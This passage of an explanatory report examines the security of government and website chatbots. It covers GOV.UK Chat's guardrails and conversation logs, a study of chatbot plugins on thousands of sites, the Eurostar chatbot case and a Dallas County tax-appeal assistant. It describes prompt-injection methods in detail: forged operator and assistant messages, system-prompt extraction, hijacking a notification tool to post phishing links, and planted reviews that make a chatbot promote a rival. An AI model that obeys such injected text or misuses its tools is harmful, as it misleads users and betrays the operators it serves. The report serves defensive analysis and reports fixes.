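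On that route the software searches the store and gives the model the closest passages in a structured format, each labelled with its page description and headings. The system prompt tells the model to answer only from those passages. DSIT says GDS "specifically requests" that the model ignore what it learned in training, but the model may not comply. These instructions help ordinary users by making answers more accurate and discouraging invented links, but they are the weakest part of the design against someone trying to override them.

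A final model call checks the finished answer against a numbered list of rules on subjects such as personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric. It returns the numbers of any rules the answer broke, and the software withholds any answer that broke one. The plumber's question might trigger a false alarm because it is about having broken the law. A later section covers filters that refuse honest people.

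GDS added this last check in 2024, after colleagues trying to break the system produced "problematic scenarios" that the team did not believe it could fix by rewriting the prompt. The team considered a separate model call for each rule, which would have made failures easier to trace but the checks slower and more expensive. It chose one call for all the rules, partly to meet the pilot's deadline, and noted that a long combined prompt might fail. It worried most about blocking good answers, and accepted that some bad ones would get through because the pilot was closed. That was reasonable for invited testers, but Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* reports that the app had 563,000 registered users when GDS announced the chatbot's release in May 2026.

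GDS also avoids fixes like Van Buren County's ban on a phrase. GDS engineers write that the product covers too many topics for them to patch it for particular questions, so they need changes that work everywhere.

### How far the checks can be trusted

The checks on GOV.UK Chat's questions and answers may miss the same attacks. The transparency record lists a single language model, Claude Sonnet 4, for sorting questions, writing answers and checking them, and a phrasing that confuses a model in one job may well confuse it in the next. If each check missed one attack in twenty and their mistakes were independent, only one attack in 400 would get past both. If they shared some mistakes, the figure would be between one in 400 and one in twenty. The testers of EduBot, the education chatbot, got a malicious link past its reply check by asking for the answer as code, and GDS's check could have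 a similar gap.

GDS has given good evidence that the model-based checks can be manipulated. *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* explains that GDS published most of the program but kept the prompts private because its jailbreak testing had shown that someone with them would have a significant advantage in making the system misbehave. By contrast, DSIT says that a detailed paper on the page-filtering method is available. An attacker who knows exactly how the page filter works still can't retrieve a page it removed, but one who knows how the jailbreak check works can write a prompt that gets around it.

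The demand for faster answers will put pressure on the final check, which currently reads the whole answer before the user sees any of it. Answers took 10.7 seconds on average in testing, and users were more satisfied when GDS simulated faster ones. GDS is considering streaming, which shows the start of an answer while the model is still writing the rest, but acknowledges that this would mean redesigning some of its guardrails. If the check rejected a streamed answer halfway through, an attacker would already have read the first half, which would be enough for someone who only wants an embarrassing screenshot.

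### Tests, pilots and 508 attempts

The AI Security Institute, the government body that studies risks from advanced AI, attacked the assistant before its wider release. So did the testers who carried out the IT health check, a security test that GDS completed in September 2025. DSIT reports that both found the assistant resilient overall, and that both said nobody can guarantee every attempt will fail. It doesn't say how many attacks were tried or how many worked. The institute is also part of DSIT, so some of the reassurance comes from within the department.

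That cautious wording is justified. In *GOV.UK Chat* (2024), a post about jailbreaking published just before the web pilot, GDS admitted that its testers had already made the system misbehave. It added that ordinary users were very unlikely to see such output, because only people trying to force it would get it. This is correct for an assistant that reads only government pages and replies only to the person typing.

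The pilots were large for a government chatbot. In the first, 10,136 people asked 23,838 questions on the web, and in the second, 641 people asked 2,670 questions in the app over four weeks. GDS counted 508 jailbreak attempts across both, about one for every fifty questions, and reports that its guardrails stopped all of them.

That is a good result, but it doesn't show that the guardrails always work. GDS doesn't explain how it identified the 508 attempts. If it counted only messages that the jailbreak check had flagged, the total would leave out any attempt that got past the check, so a perfect score would be guaranteed. Staff also reviewed conversations by hand, which may have caught some of these. Even if the count is complete, 508 failures in a row are statistically compatible with a success rate of up to about one in 170, assuming that the attempts were independent and that future attackers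 are no better than the pilots' users. The second assumption is doubtful, because someone prepared to spend a week on an attack is likely to do better than pilot users who tried a trick or two.

Ordinary mistakes were more common than attacks. GDS's best accuracy score is 90%, up from 76% in its earliest test, and it says inaccurate answers often cover only part of the question. In the earlier trial with 1,000 invited users, some people dismissed the risk of error because they trusted the GOV.UK name. That trust would also make a doctored screenshot more convincing, although someone could fake one without using the chatbot.

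### The conversation log

The plumber's question passed every check, and the system stored it. DSIT says the database keeps questions, answers and details of each model response for 12 months. As with Marty, these conversations are probably the most sensitive data in the system.

People often include personal details when they ask for help online. GDS's launch announcement, *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026), lists tax, driving and transport, and benefits as the subjects in most demand. One reader commented under that post to ask for help with a visa and gave a name, a passport number and an application number; the numbers are blank in the published version. GDS staff had to edit several comments under an earlier post for the same reason. Those readers were writing on a public page, and they would probably be less guarded in what looks like a private chat.

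The pattern check would catch some of this. DSIT gives phone numbers, email addresses and card numbers as examples of several common formats it covers, so passport numbers may or may not be included. Personal details in free text are harder to catch. Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot* notes that users can include their salary. Someone who writes that she went on claiming a benefit after her partner moved in has disclosed something far more damaging than a phone number, in a sentence with no format for software to recognise.

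GDS's statements differ on whether GOV.UK Chat filters out all personal data. The launch announcement describes the system as filtering out any personal information that users provide. The terms and conditions, *GOV.UK Chat* (2025), are more accurate. Under them, users agree not to enter personal data, and the system will process whatever the filter misses.

Users need a GOV.UK One Login account, the government's single sign-in, and the system groups each person's conversations under a code linked to that account. Which? reports that the government stores this data separately from One Login identities, so a thief who copied the database would not find a name beside each question. But a year of questions under one code may still identify a person. For example, a landlord with three flats in a small town could probably be identified if he asked about his late tax return, his divorce and his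 planning application.

Prompt injection is an unlikely way to steal the log because, as far as the published design shows, the model has no tool for searching other people's conversations. A thief would use older methods, such as a staff member's password or a badly configured copy. DSIT says that only authorised members of the AI team can read the data, that the database is encrypted, and that the system records access to the administration site. The team also analyses questions and answers in Google's BigQuery, so there is more than one copy to protect. GDS's *Support GOV.UK Chat* describes a web page on which staff observe what users do, so an attacker could also try the magazine subscription card trick.

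A partner or parent could misuse the conversation history without breaking in, by picking up an unlocked phone and reading it in the app. Which? says the history lasts 90 days. GDS advises people who share devices to clear it, but this removes it only from the phone, and the server keeps its copy until the 12 months are up.

The government could also read the log. Under the privacy notice, GDS will share data when the law requires it, for example under a court order, or to prevent fraud or other crime. Nothing suggests that GDS searches the log for people who underpay tax. Still, the plumber may think his question is anonymous, when it is a written admission stored in a government database under a code linked to his sign-in.

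GDS uses the logged conversations to measure accuracy and investigate abuse, and the 2024 design mentions a record of the system's behaviour "in case of any liability issues". A log also lets an office answer a misleading screenshot, as Van Buren County pointed out. But few of these uses need a full year of everyone's exact words. Users asked more than 15,000 questions in the first seven weeks after release, and at that pace a year's log would hold over 100,000. GDS could keep its statistics for 12 months and delete the text of most questions much sooner, which would reduce the possible loss, as the page filter does.

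### From answering to acting

GDS made the assistant available to app users without publicity on 26 March 2026 and announced it on 14 May. Users have to sign in and then opt in, according to the government's press release, *Millions to get faster easier access to government support* (2026). In August, GDS still called the assistant experimental in *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) and said that it answers only from GOV.UK guidance. GDS also planned to start testing ways to offer it on the GOV.UK website later in the year.

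The larger change would be an assistant that carries out tasks. GDS wrote in *GOV.UK has entered the chat* (December 2025) that it was exploring simple transactions through the chat, inspired by Ukraine's Diia.AI, and ways to pass users to a department's staff or its own AI agent. It was also looking at putting the chatbot inside departments' existing services. There is demand for this, since some people in the pilots wanted to talk to an adviser who could see their personal information.

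Meanwhile, in *GOV.UK app*, Cummings (2026), the director responsible for GOV.UK's products, announced a test in July of showing people their driver and vehicle records inside the app. This feature is separate from the chatbot, and she doesn't describe any link between them, but it puts both behind the same sign-in. She also wrote that GDS was exploring how AI agents could help users complete tasks.

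Plans for a separate project are further along. In January 2026 the government chose Anthropic to help build an assistant for job-seekers, which Anthropic says will guide people through government processes as well as answer questions. DSIT's *Top British AI expertise to help spark renewal of public services* says that using it will be entirely optional and that a pilot was expected to begin later in 2026. Users will keep control of their data and can opt out at any time, according to The Decoder's *UK government taps Anthropic AI to help citizens find jobs*.

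Either project would change all three answers in the threat model. At present the assistant can read public pages. If it were connected to accounts, it could also read a person's licence, benefit claim or tax balance. The page filter would not protect that data, which would arrive through tools without passing through the store. Protection would then depend largely on whether ordinary software limits each lookup to the person who signed in, which a later section covers.

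Other people would also be able to write the text the assistant reads. A job-seekers' assistant needs to read vacancies to be useful, and these are written by employers and anyone else who can get an advert accepted. A sentence planted in an advert would enter the conversation of every user whose search found that advert. A hand-over to another department's agent would bring in that agent's text and whatever it had read.

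Finally, the assistant could gain the ability to act for users, such as by submitting forms. Today the worst it can do is show one person a bad answer. If it could submit forms, a planted instruction could make it submit the wrong one with the user's own permissions, and the user might not notice for weeks. An assistant that holds private records, reads strangers' text and can send information out also has all three parts of Willison's dangerous combination, while GOV.UK Chat now has almost none of them.

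An assistant that books an appointment or updates an address needs the phone number or email address that the pattern check now rejects. GDS would have to loosen this safeguard to let some personal data through, and more of it would then end up in the log.

The better protection is to limit the action. *Know Your Agent* (Loosemore, 2026), a briefing from the consultancy Public Digital, recommends a spending cap, a fresh confirmation from the person, a receipt and a way to undo the result. These recommendations are for the AI agents that citizens will send to public services, but they also apply to an agent the government supplies, because the limits still work when somebody has hijacked the software. Before changing the bank account that receives a benefit, for example, the app could show the old and new account numbers on a screen that the model cannot write to, and wait for the user to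 approve. If the model wrote that screen, an attacker who controlled the model could describe the change as something else.

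## Chatbot plugins on 10,000 websites: what an instruction to stay on topic prevents

GDS has engineers who could design GOV.UK Chat's checks. A town or small county is more likely to install a plugin, which adds a ready-made chatbot to its website and sends visitors' questions to a commercial language model. Staff choose a model, fill in a system prompt and let the plugin copy the site's pages into its document store.

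Kaya and colleagues, at the University of California, Santa Barbara, examined 17 chatbot plugins. They searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, for traces of each plugin in the pages' code, and found them on 10,417 websites in August 2024 and 17,474 in April 2025. The sites included those of local governments, universities, charities and airports, but the researchers don't count governments separately. They left out larger customer-service platforms such as Zendesk, which they consider less prone to the flaws they were looking for, so a city that buys from one of those can't infer much from the results.

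A chatbot's mark in a site's code does not mean that the chatbot works. When the researchers visited 200 of the sites at random in September 2024, only 125 had a chatbot that answered. Another 37 showed a chat window but gave no usable reply, in 13 cases because the owner had used up an OpenAI account's quota. The numbers of affected sites below are therefore perhaps a third too high as counts of sites with working chatbots.

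### A conversation history kept in the browser

A language model doesn't retain earlier messages, so the surrounding software has to send it the whole conversation every time. The software can store that conversation on a server or in the visitor's browser. Eight of the 17 plugins, on about 8,000 of the sites, stored it in the browser, which sent the full history with each new question. These plugins passed the history to the model without checking that it was genuine.

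A visitor who knows how to edit a web request can change or delete the record of the assistant's earlier replies. With seven of the eight plugins, an attacker could also insert messages labelled as coming from the operator, which the model then read alongside the real system prompt.

Forged requests defeat the instruction hierarchy, which relies on role labels. Model makers train on examples in which a user tries to override the operator and the model refuses. In a forged request, the attacker's text carries the operator's label, so even a model that has learned the hierarchy perfectly will obey the attacker. Kaya and colleagues point out that the attacker needs to change only one token, the one that marks who is speaking.

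Forged assistant messages have no such official rank, but they also work, probably because a model tends to stay consistent with what it appears to have already said. *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers* (Giovanny, Bayuningtyas and Mukharom, 2026) cites work by Duan and Qian in which forged assistant messages got past models' safety training. For a tax office, the worst case may be an assistant that asks visitors to prove their identity and keeps the only record of that proof in the conversation. A visitor who can rewrite the conversation can add the proof and use it to get into other people's records.

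The attack is also hard to detect afterwards. None of the eight plugins showed the forged messages in the dashboard where a site's staff read conversations. Van Buren County responded to a misleading screenshot by saying that it logs every interaction, but with one of these plugins the log would show an innocent question followed by a bizarre reply. Staff would reasonably conclude that the chatbot had malfunctioned. For three of the plugins, the forged text did appear in the model company's own records, which a site owner with the right account can read but might not think to check.

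### Asking 300 live chatbots for their instructions

To find out what operators write in their system prompts, the researchers used the flaw on 300 randomly chosen sites running the most popular plugin. Asking the chatbot for its system prompt worked on 1% of them. Adding a forged system message that told the model to reveal its prompt worked on 56%, and adding a forged assistant message worked on 55%. Together, the methods recovered prompts from 219 chatbots, or 73%.

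The researchers did not have the original prompts to compare with the replies, so they counted a leak when a reply contained at least three sentences that read like instructions to a chatbot. A model can invent such sentences, but most of the leaks were probably genuine. Of the recovered prompts, 76% contained more than four-fifths of a template that the plugin's maker publishes, and 31% were exact copies. A model inventing its instructions would be very unlikely to match the template so closely.

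The jump from 1% to 56% overstates the effect of forging messages, because the forged messages also contained a persuasive pretext, while in the 1% case the visitor merely asked. In a laboratory test, the researchers sent the same pretext as an ordinary user message and as a forged assistant message. Against the loosest of three system prompts, the ordinary message worked in 2.8 of 10 attempts and the forged one in 4.1. Against the stricter prompts, the ordinary message almost never worked, while the forged one worked about as often as before.

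About 97% of the recovered prompts told the chatbot to turn away questions outside its scope (roughly 96% in the paper's appendix). On most of these sites, this rule, which operators had written or inherited, did not keep the prompt private once an attacker could forge messages.

This did little harm to most of them. The researchers describe most of the changes to the templates as harmless, such as adding a name for the chatbot, the organisation's address or a friendlier tone. An attacker who wants to know how such a chatbot works can read the template. About 5% of the prompts told the chatbot to collect names or contact details, which raises privacy questions whether or not anyone steals the prompt. GDS has a better reason to keep its prompts private because it wrote them for a single system.

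Some plugins exposed information without any prompt injection. Four sent the operator's system prompt to the visitor's browser in plain text. Another, on more than 130 sites, exposed the key to the owner's OpenAI account, which a stranger could have used to run up charges. An early poster on the project from the ACTION AI Institute described three plugins on over 250 university websites that exposed uploaded documents word for word, including material that may not have been public. An office that uploads an internal manual for its assistant to paraphrase should assume that visitors may be able to read the manual itself.

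The researchers put contact details in every request to the chatbots they tested, ran a web page that explained the study and how to opt out, kept the data within the team and changed nothing on the sites. But requests to this plugin go to the plugin company's servers, so the site owners probably never saw the offer to opt out. The researchers reported their findings through the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws.

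### What a stricter prompt changed

Nearly all the live sites told their chatbots to stay on topic, so the researchers couldn't use them to measure how much that instruction helps. Instead, they built their own copy of a plugin chatbot, loaded it with 35 product pages from Nalgene, which sells reusable water bottles, and ran it on 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

The researchers wrote three system prompts based on those they had found in use. The loosest told the chatbot to act as a sales agent and respond positively. A hardened version told it not to perform tasks unrelated to its role and its documents. The strictest also explicitly forbade coding. They then attacked each combination of model and prompt with three aims: to extract the system prompt, to get the chatbot to write a short, well-known Python program, and to misuse a tool that sends notifications to staff. They made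 ten attempts at each, sending the attack as either an ordinary user message or a forged one.

These are the average numbers of successes in ten attempts, across all 11 models, from Kaya and colleagues' results.

| Attacker's aim | How the text arrived | Loosest prompt | Hardened prompt | Hardened, coding banned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | User message | 2.8 | 0 | 0.1 |
| System prompt | Forged assistant message | 4.1 | 3.8 | 4.2 |
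| Off-topic code | User message | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Off-topic code | Forged assistant message | 5.9 | 3.8 | 1.5 |
| Tool misuse | User message | 3.7 | 3.8 | 3.7 |
| Tool misuse | Forged assistant message | 4.8 | 6.7 | 7.1 |

When attackers could only type into the chat window, hardening the prompt completely stopped the models from writing off-topic code. This is the best evidence so far that a topic instruction has an effect, though nearly all of the improvement came from one model. With the loosest prompt, the attack succeeded in 11 of 110 attempts. (The paper's text puts this at approximately 20%, which doesn't match its own table.) Ten of those successes came from Gemini 2.0 Flash, which wrote the code every time, and one came from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other nine models never wrote it with any of the prompts, so hardening made no measurable difference to them.

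The loosest prompt may not have been very loose either. The researchers describe it as lacking strict limits on unrelated tasks, but the template they based it on includes an instruction to refuse any question that isn't about the supplied information. If the tested version kept that instruction, the experiment compared a brief topic rule with a longer one.

The zeros also need some caution, because ten failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate of up to about one in four for any single model. The attacker also asked for code openly, and the researchers used the most effective of five wordings for each aim rather than searching for the best possible attack. EduBot and the Qwen model that Lei and colleagues tested also refused most open requests but gave way to disguised ones. A hardened prompt will probably stop casual visitors but only slow down someone who keeps trying.

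Marty's second visitor used a poor method by telling the chatbot to ignore its rules. In a smaller side test, attacks that began by telling the model to ignore its previous instructions did worst. The researchers suggest this is because model makers train specifically against this well-known opening. Resisting it is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot can resist other attacks.

Van Buren County's response, a rule against programming advice, resembles the strictest prompt in the experiment. Against forged assistant messages, explicitly forbidding coding cut successful attacks from 3.8 to 1.5 in ten. The researchers could test forged system messages only on OpenAI's models, where successful attacks fell from 9.8 in ten with the loosest prompt to 6.2 and then 2.4 as the prompts became stricter. So naming the unwanted activity helps, at least against that activity. But one of the five OpenAI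 models, GPT-4.1 mini, still obeyed the forged system message all ten times, and no operator can name everything a general model can do.

The published attack texts are all in English, but the researchers found plugins on sites in 93 languages. They cite earlier work showing that models comply more readily with malicious requests in languages with little training data. An instruction that works in English may therefore be less effective in some of the languages that Cuyahoga County's assistant offers.

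### Why a rule about subjects does not govern tools

Tool misuse was different. The shop's chatbot could message staff on Slack, a workplace chat service, when a customer mentioned the brand or a purchase. The operator's instructions named the channel to use and the topics to report. The attacker tried to get the chatbot to post a phishing link, in place of the topic, in a channel that the whole company could read.

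An ordinary user message got the models to send the malicious notification in 3.7 of 10 attempts on average, and hardening the prompt made no difference. Four models (Claude 3.5 Haiku and the three Gemini models) sent it in all ten attempts under every prompt, while the other seven together sent it once or twice in 70 attempts. Kaya and colleagues write that user messages succeeded in 20–100% of cases depending on the provider, but their table shows 2% or less for OpenAI's models. For an office with a notification tool, changing the model would have done far more to prevent this attack than rewriting the topic rule.

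The topic rule fails here because the attack doesn't break it. A hardened prompt lists what the chatbot may discuss and which kinds of task it may do. Sending a notification is a permitted task, and the customer has mentioned something. The attacker changes the values that the model fills in when it calls the tool, here the notification's channel and topic. A rule would have to cover those values to stop the attack.

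The same would happen with a tax assistant that emails reminders of due dates. An attacker who got it to send a reminder to someone else, or to include a different payment link, would still be on the topic of property tax. In the case Heaton describes, the email feature that De Ceukelaire used for phishing was also doing its ordinary job of sending a transcript.

In the experiment, only a sentence in the prompt limited the channels, and the tool posted to whichever one the model specified. An operator could instead fix the channel in the software and let the model choose only from a short list of topics, or only whether to send a notification. An attacker could then trigger an unnecessary message but not a dangerous one. The researchers tried an easier remedy: they had a language model rewrite the tool's instructions to include explicit warnings against hijacking. Success rates fell by 40–75%,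 but many attacks still worked. The reviewers who accepted the paper for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy noted that it remains unclear how well such defences work against attackers who adapt to them.

In the last row of the table, where the attack arrived as a forged assistant message, tool misuse unexpectedly rose from 4.8 to 7.1 times in ten as the prompt became stricter. GPT-4o went from never misusing the tool to misusing it seven times in ten, which is too large a change to attribute to chance. The researchers don't explain the pattern. Perhaps a prompt full of firm orders makes some models more likely to follow anything phrased as an order, but nobody has tested that.

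How much this matters on real websites depends on how many chatbots have tools. The most popular plugin introduced tools in February 2025, and by April the researchers counted 144 chatbots using them, out of about 7,600 sites with that plugin. Web search and appointment booking were the most common. Another 42 chatbots used functions that site owners had defined themselves, and details leaked by the plugin suggested that these included database access, order lookups and password recovery. The researchers did not try to misuse these functions, because a successful test could have changed somebody's records.

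### Customer reviews in the chatbot's answers

Fifteen of the plugins can automatically copy a website's pages into the document store, and they copied all visible text, including text written by strangers. To check whether this had happened on real sites, the researchers examined 100 online shops with working chatbots, all using the most popular plugin. Of these, 36 displayed customer reviews or comments on their product pages. The researchers asked each of the 36 chatbots why a particular customer had complained about a particular product, and 13 answered with details from the reviews.

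That is 13% of the sample but more than a third of the shops where it could have happened. The true figure is probably higher, because the researchers asked each chatbot at most five questions and several chatbots declined to talk about individual customers. The test showed only that a stranger's text could reach the model. Nobody had attacked these shops, and the researchers planted nothing on live sites.

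The researchers planted a review in their own copy of the shop. It told the chatbot to look up a rival brand and show the results, with links, to a customer who had asked about a bottle. The outcome depended heavily on how the plugin labelled the text it retrieved. Seven of the plugins gave that text the operator's authority instead of labelling it as a tool result. With the hardened prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 promoted the rival in nine of ten attempts when the copied page was appended to the system prompt, and in none when the page was labelled as a tool result. Across all 11 models, about 6–9% of attacks still succeeded with that prompt and the tool-result label.

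An instruction to stay on topic reduced these attacks by 20–40%. It could hardly do more, because the customer had asked about water bottles and the chatbot was still on that topic.

Kaya and colleagues suggest keeping text written by site visitors out of the chatbot's data store. Their program to detect the user-written sections of a web page was tested on three pages from each of ten online shops. It found every such section, with one false positive, and cost about five cents a page. Government sites have fewer reviews and more public comments in PDF files, and nobody has tested the program on those files.

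### Fixes, and models that have since changed

The researchers reported the history flaw to the makers of all eight plugins in October 2024, and four replied within three days. The maker of the most popular one moved the conversation history to its own servers by December and tightened its template prompts, which now forbid coding. The researchers think users had probably been complaining about abuse. The field results for that plugin are therefore out of date.

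The maker of the second most popular plugin replied that some customers' set-ups rely on modifying messages, and added a warning to its log but did not fix the vulnerability. The other six makers had taken no effective action on forged histories when the paper came out. In the April 2025 counts, the seven unfixed plugins were on nearly 5,700 sites. The two largest makers also heard about the risk from copied reviews, and neither acted on it.

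All 11 models date from 2024 or 2025, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on models released in 2026. Newer models may well do better. Claude Sonnet 4, one of the newest models tested, resisted all 90 attacks sent as ordinary user messages. GDS was using that model for GOV.UK Chat in autumn 2025. The tool attack succeeded every time against the older Claude 3.5 Haiku.

But progress was uneven. With the loosest prompt, Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote the off-topic code for an ordinary user every time, while Gemini 2.5 Pro never wrote it with any prompt. Both models still misused the tool in every attempt. Sonnet 4 misused it in all 30 attempts when the request came as a forged assistant message. The researchers suspect that more capable models are sometimes easier to attack through text appended to the system prompt because they are better at following instructions placed there. If so,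 a newer model won't make up for a plugin that mislabels its text, and could make attacks easier.

### Eurostar's signed messages

Kaya and colleagues recommend storing the conversation on the server. If that isn't possible, they suggest that the server sign each genuine message with a code that only someone with a secret key could produce. The chatbot run by Eurostar, the cross-Channel train operator, used signatures but was still open to forged conversation histories.

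Pen Test Partners, the security firm that tested Eurostar's chatbot, reports in *Eurostar AI vulnerability* that the browser sent the conversation with each question, as with the eight plugins. A guardrail checked the newest message. If the message was acceptable, the server marked it as passed and signed it. Otherwise, the server returned a fixed apology. It never checked the signatures on older messages.

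Ross Donald, who carried out the test, could therefore send a harmless question and rewrite an earlier message in the conversation. The guardrail approved the question without examining the rewritten message, and the model received the whole conversation. *Eurostar’s Chatbot Goes Off the Rails, Security Firm Finds* (Willing, 2025) reports that Donald got the chatbot to reveal its system prompt and the name of the underlying model.

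Donald also got the chatbot to answer with web code of his choosing, which the chat window ran instead of displaying. In the test this affected only his own browser, but the server accepted made-up conversation IDs, and he thought an attacker might be able to plant code in another customer's chat, though he did not try it.

City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed* quotes Eurostar as saying that the chatbot had no access to other systems and that no sensitive customer data was at risk. Donald agrees that the injection exposed nobody else's data, though the headline may have given readers a worse impression.

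*Eurostar chatbot analysis*, written by someone who works on Promptfoo, a tool for testing language models against attacks, goes further and argues that most of this was not a vulnerability. Getting past a public help chatbot's guardrail only lets a visitor steer the model with different text, as one should expect of a language model. System prompts are not very secret either, since Anthropic and xAI publish some of theirs. On this view, the web code was the only clear bug, and a minor one unless the code could reach someone else's screen.

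This is right for a chatbot that only reads public pages and takes no actions, and it fits what happened to Marty. But it is a weaker reason to leave the flaw in place. Donald worried that chatbots later get access to bookings and accounts, and the staff who connect the account lookup are unlikely to re-examine how the history is stored. An attacker could then use the flaw he found to begin a real attack. The critic accepts that Donald's recommended repairs are good engineering.

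Pen Test Partners took longer to report the problem than to find it. The firm wrote to Eurostar on 11 June 2025 and again a week later, but got no reply. After nearly a month, a colleague contacted Eurostar's head of security through LinkedIn. Eurostar had meanwhile outsourced its reporting process and had no record of the message, and at one point it suggested that the researchers were attempting blackmail. It fixed the flaws before the firm published them in December. A county that installs a plugin should have a monitored address for such reports, particularly since the plugin's dashboard may not show the problem.

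### Checking the whole history

The check that Eurostar needed has to cover every message. *Epistemic Policy Divergence in Multi-Turn LLM Contamination* (2026) describes one version. After each reply, the software computes a short code called a hash from the whole conversation and stores it. Before the next reply, it computes the hash again. Changing a single word changes the hash, so if the two differ, the software discards the altered conversation and restores the last clean copy before the model sees the forgery. This works only if an attacker can't reach the stored hash or compute a matching one, so a hash kept in the browser without a secret key would not protect the conversation.

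Giovanny and colleagues tested checks of this kind and caught altered histories 126 out of 126 times with each model, with no false alarms. This is close to what the mathematics guarantees, so the test mainly shows that the software worked, though a perfect score would be suspicious for a filter that judges meaning. The result also doesn't depend on which model the office uses or how well it resists persuasion.

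The check protects only the conversation history. In the *Epistemic Policy Divergence* experiments, every conversation with the attack in the current message passed the check, because nobody had altered the history. Giovanny and colleagues also tried to filter out instructions in the current message. Their filter stopped all those with a recognisable form, but when they reworded the instructions to remove the telltale markers, the models followed them nearly half the time, about as often as with no filter. Once an office fixes the history flaw, attackers have to go back to typing into the chat window, where the topic rule has some effect but the tools still need their own limits.

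To check for the flaw, an office can ask the supplier where the conversation is stored between questions, and have a tester alter one of the assistant's earlier replies in the browser's request. If the chatbot then answers as though the altered reply were genuine, the plugin has the flaw.

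## A property-tax appeal assistant in Dallas County: which tax records are worth attacking

In May 2026, researchers from four US universities sent postcards to 45,200 households in Dallas County, Texas, inviting them to a website that would help them appeal the official valuation of their property. A lower valuation usually means a lower tax bill. Half of the households got a version of the site with a chatbot. The researchers designed the site, so it was not an official service.

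Marty and GOV.UK Chat answer everyone from the same public pages. The Dallas chatbot advised each household on its own property, and a homeowner who took its advice might pay less tax. Nobody has reported an attack on it, so any account of what an attacker could have gained is an inference from how the site worked and what Texas law keeps private.

### One postcard, two websites

*Artificial Intelligence and Tax Behavior* (Holz, 2026) set out the plan in a public registry as the experiment began. Homeowners had until 15 May to file a protest, the Texas term for an appeal. Every version of the site offered supporting evidence and a step-by-step guide. The team also tried two chatbots, a human-sounding one called Marina and a more mechanical one called TaxBot. The cards arrived partway through the filing season, so the team planned to leave out households that had already filed or hired an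 agent.

*Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI* (Holz, Perez-Truglia and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 645 households. Of those offered the chatbot, 78% started a conversation. Among households offered it, 50.5% filed an appeal themselves, compared with 41.4% of those not offered it, a difference of 9.1 percentage points. If the chatbot influenced only the people who talked to it, its effect on them was closer to 12 points.

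With about 320 households in each group, the true effect could be anywhere from about 1 to 17 points. The 645 households were only 1.4% of those that got a card, and they had chosen to visit a website about tax appeals, so the chatbot might have had a smaller effect on people with no interest in appealing.

A land-taxation wiki's summary of the full paper, also titled *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, adds some detail on how the chatbot helped. Households that had it spent an average of 17.3 minutes on the site, compared with 12.1 for the others, and were more likely to upload their own evidence instead of relying on the ready-made comparison reports. The chatbot seems to have helped more with judgement, such as choosing which similar homes nearby best supported the owner's case, than with the mechanics of filing.

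The published accounts give much less detail about the chatbot's data and safeguards. Its guidance was tailored to each household, so it presumably had access to that property's record. The registered plan describes a postcard with a web address and does not mention a login. The site must have had some way of matching visitors to properties, perhaps a unique web address or code on each card. If that was the only check, a neighbour who picked up the card could have opened the household's page. The neighbour would probably have learned little that they could not already look up, because most of a Texas valuation record is public.

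### What a dishonest version could change

An honest chatbot got about nine in every hundred households to take a legal step they would not otherwise have taken. This is good evidence that people act on what a tax assistant tells them, and it suggests what someone who controlled the assistant's answers could influence.

The experiment doesn't show how large that influence would be, because it measured the effect of helping people do something they were already considering. A manipulated assistant would more likely try to discourage them, which could be easier or harder. A homeowner who believes the deadline has passed won't file, however strong her case, but she may have a letter with the right date on it. At most, a hostile assistant could have stopped the 41.4% who would have filed without a chatbot.

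The loss to each person would be modest. The average property-tax bill in Dallas County is about $7,900, according to the wiki's *Taxpayer Behavior in the Age of AI*, so an appeal that cut the bill by 5% would save roughly $400 a year. A homeowner who decided not to appeal because of the chatbot's advice would probably never find out she had lost anything.

The office might not find out either. The researchers could see a nine-point difference because they had a randomly chosen comparison group without the chatbot. A tax office that gives everyone the same assistant has no such group, so if appeals fell by nine points, staff could reasonably conclude that valuations had risen less than the year before.

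Since the chatbot seems to have worked by helping people weigh evidence, an attacker could manipulate it to steer owners towards the comparable homes that support their case least, without telling an obvious lie. In an earlier field experiment, *My Taxes are Too Darn High* (Nathan, Perez-Truglia and Zentner, 2020) found that the effort of filing and concerns about fairness both significantly affected whether households protested, while party politics mattered little. A manipulated assistant could therefore use owners' concern for fairness to discourage protests, by falsely telling them that their neighbours were paying more. A topic rule would allow all of these answers.

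To influence filings across a county, though, an attacker would have to plant text in something the assistant reads for every user, such as the filing guide. The most likely attacker may be someone selling a rival service. Many owners pay an agent to appeal for them, and an agent would gain if the free assistant advised people to hire one. Kaya and colleagues used a planted customer review to make their test shop's chatbot promote a competitor.

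An office that runs its own appeal assistant has a conflict of interest even without an attacker, because appeals take up its staff's time and reduce the values it has set. A system prompt telling the assistant not to encourage appeals might seem harmless to the person who wrote it, but it could erase the nine-point gain residents got from the Dallas chatbot.

The gain was smaller among less-advantaged households, which Holz and colleagues take as suggestive evidence that the chatbot widened existing gaps. The differences were large but imprecisely estimated, and we can't infer from them who would be most exposed to a dishonest assistant. People who find it harder to use good advice may also find it harder to spot bad advice, but they may pay less attention to the chatbot.

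### What anyone may look up about a house in Texas

Texas statutes are specific enough to sort tax records by how much harm their loss would do. Under the Texas Legislature's *Tax Code*, the chief appraiser, who heads the local appraisal district, keeps a record of each taxable property that includes the owner's name and address, the value of the land and buildings, and the kind of any partial exemption. In counties with at least 120,000 people, including Dallas County, the district must post its completed records on its website and update them at least weekly, leaving out anything the law makes confidential.

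An attacker who tricks an assistant into revealing a neighbour's valuation gains nothing in Dallas County, because the appraisal district already publishes valuations on its website.

Texas law bars appraisal districts from posting some information online, although their paper or database records can still contain it. The ban covers anything that indicates an owner's age, including that the owner is 65 or older. It also covers photographs, sketches and floor plans of homes, with exceptions such as street-level pictures of the outside.

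It is easy to make the mistake of connecting an assistant to the office's internal database instead of the public website. The assistant can then tell a stranger that a particular owner gets the exemption for people over 65. The stranger doesn't need an injection, because asking which exemptions apply to a house is an ordinary property-tax question. A list of elderly owners would help people who sell fake home repairs, and a floor plan would help a burglar. The safest fix is to load the assistant from the same file that feeds the website, since staff have already removed the barred details from it.

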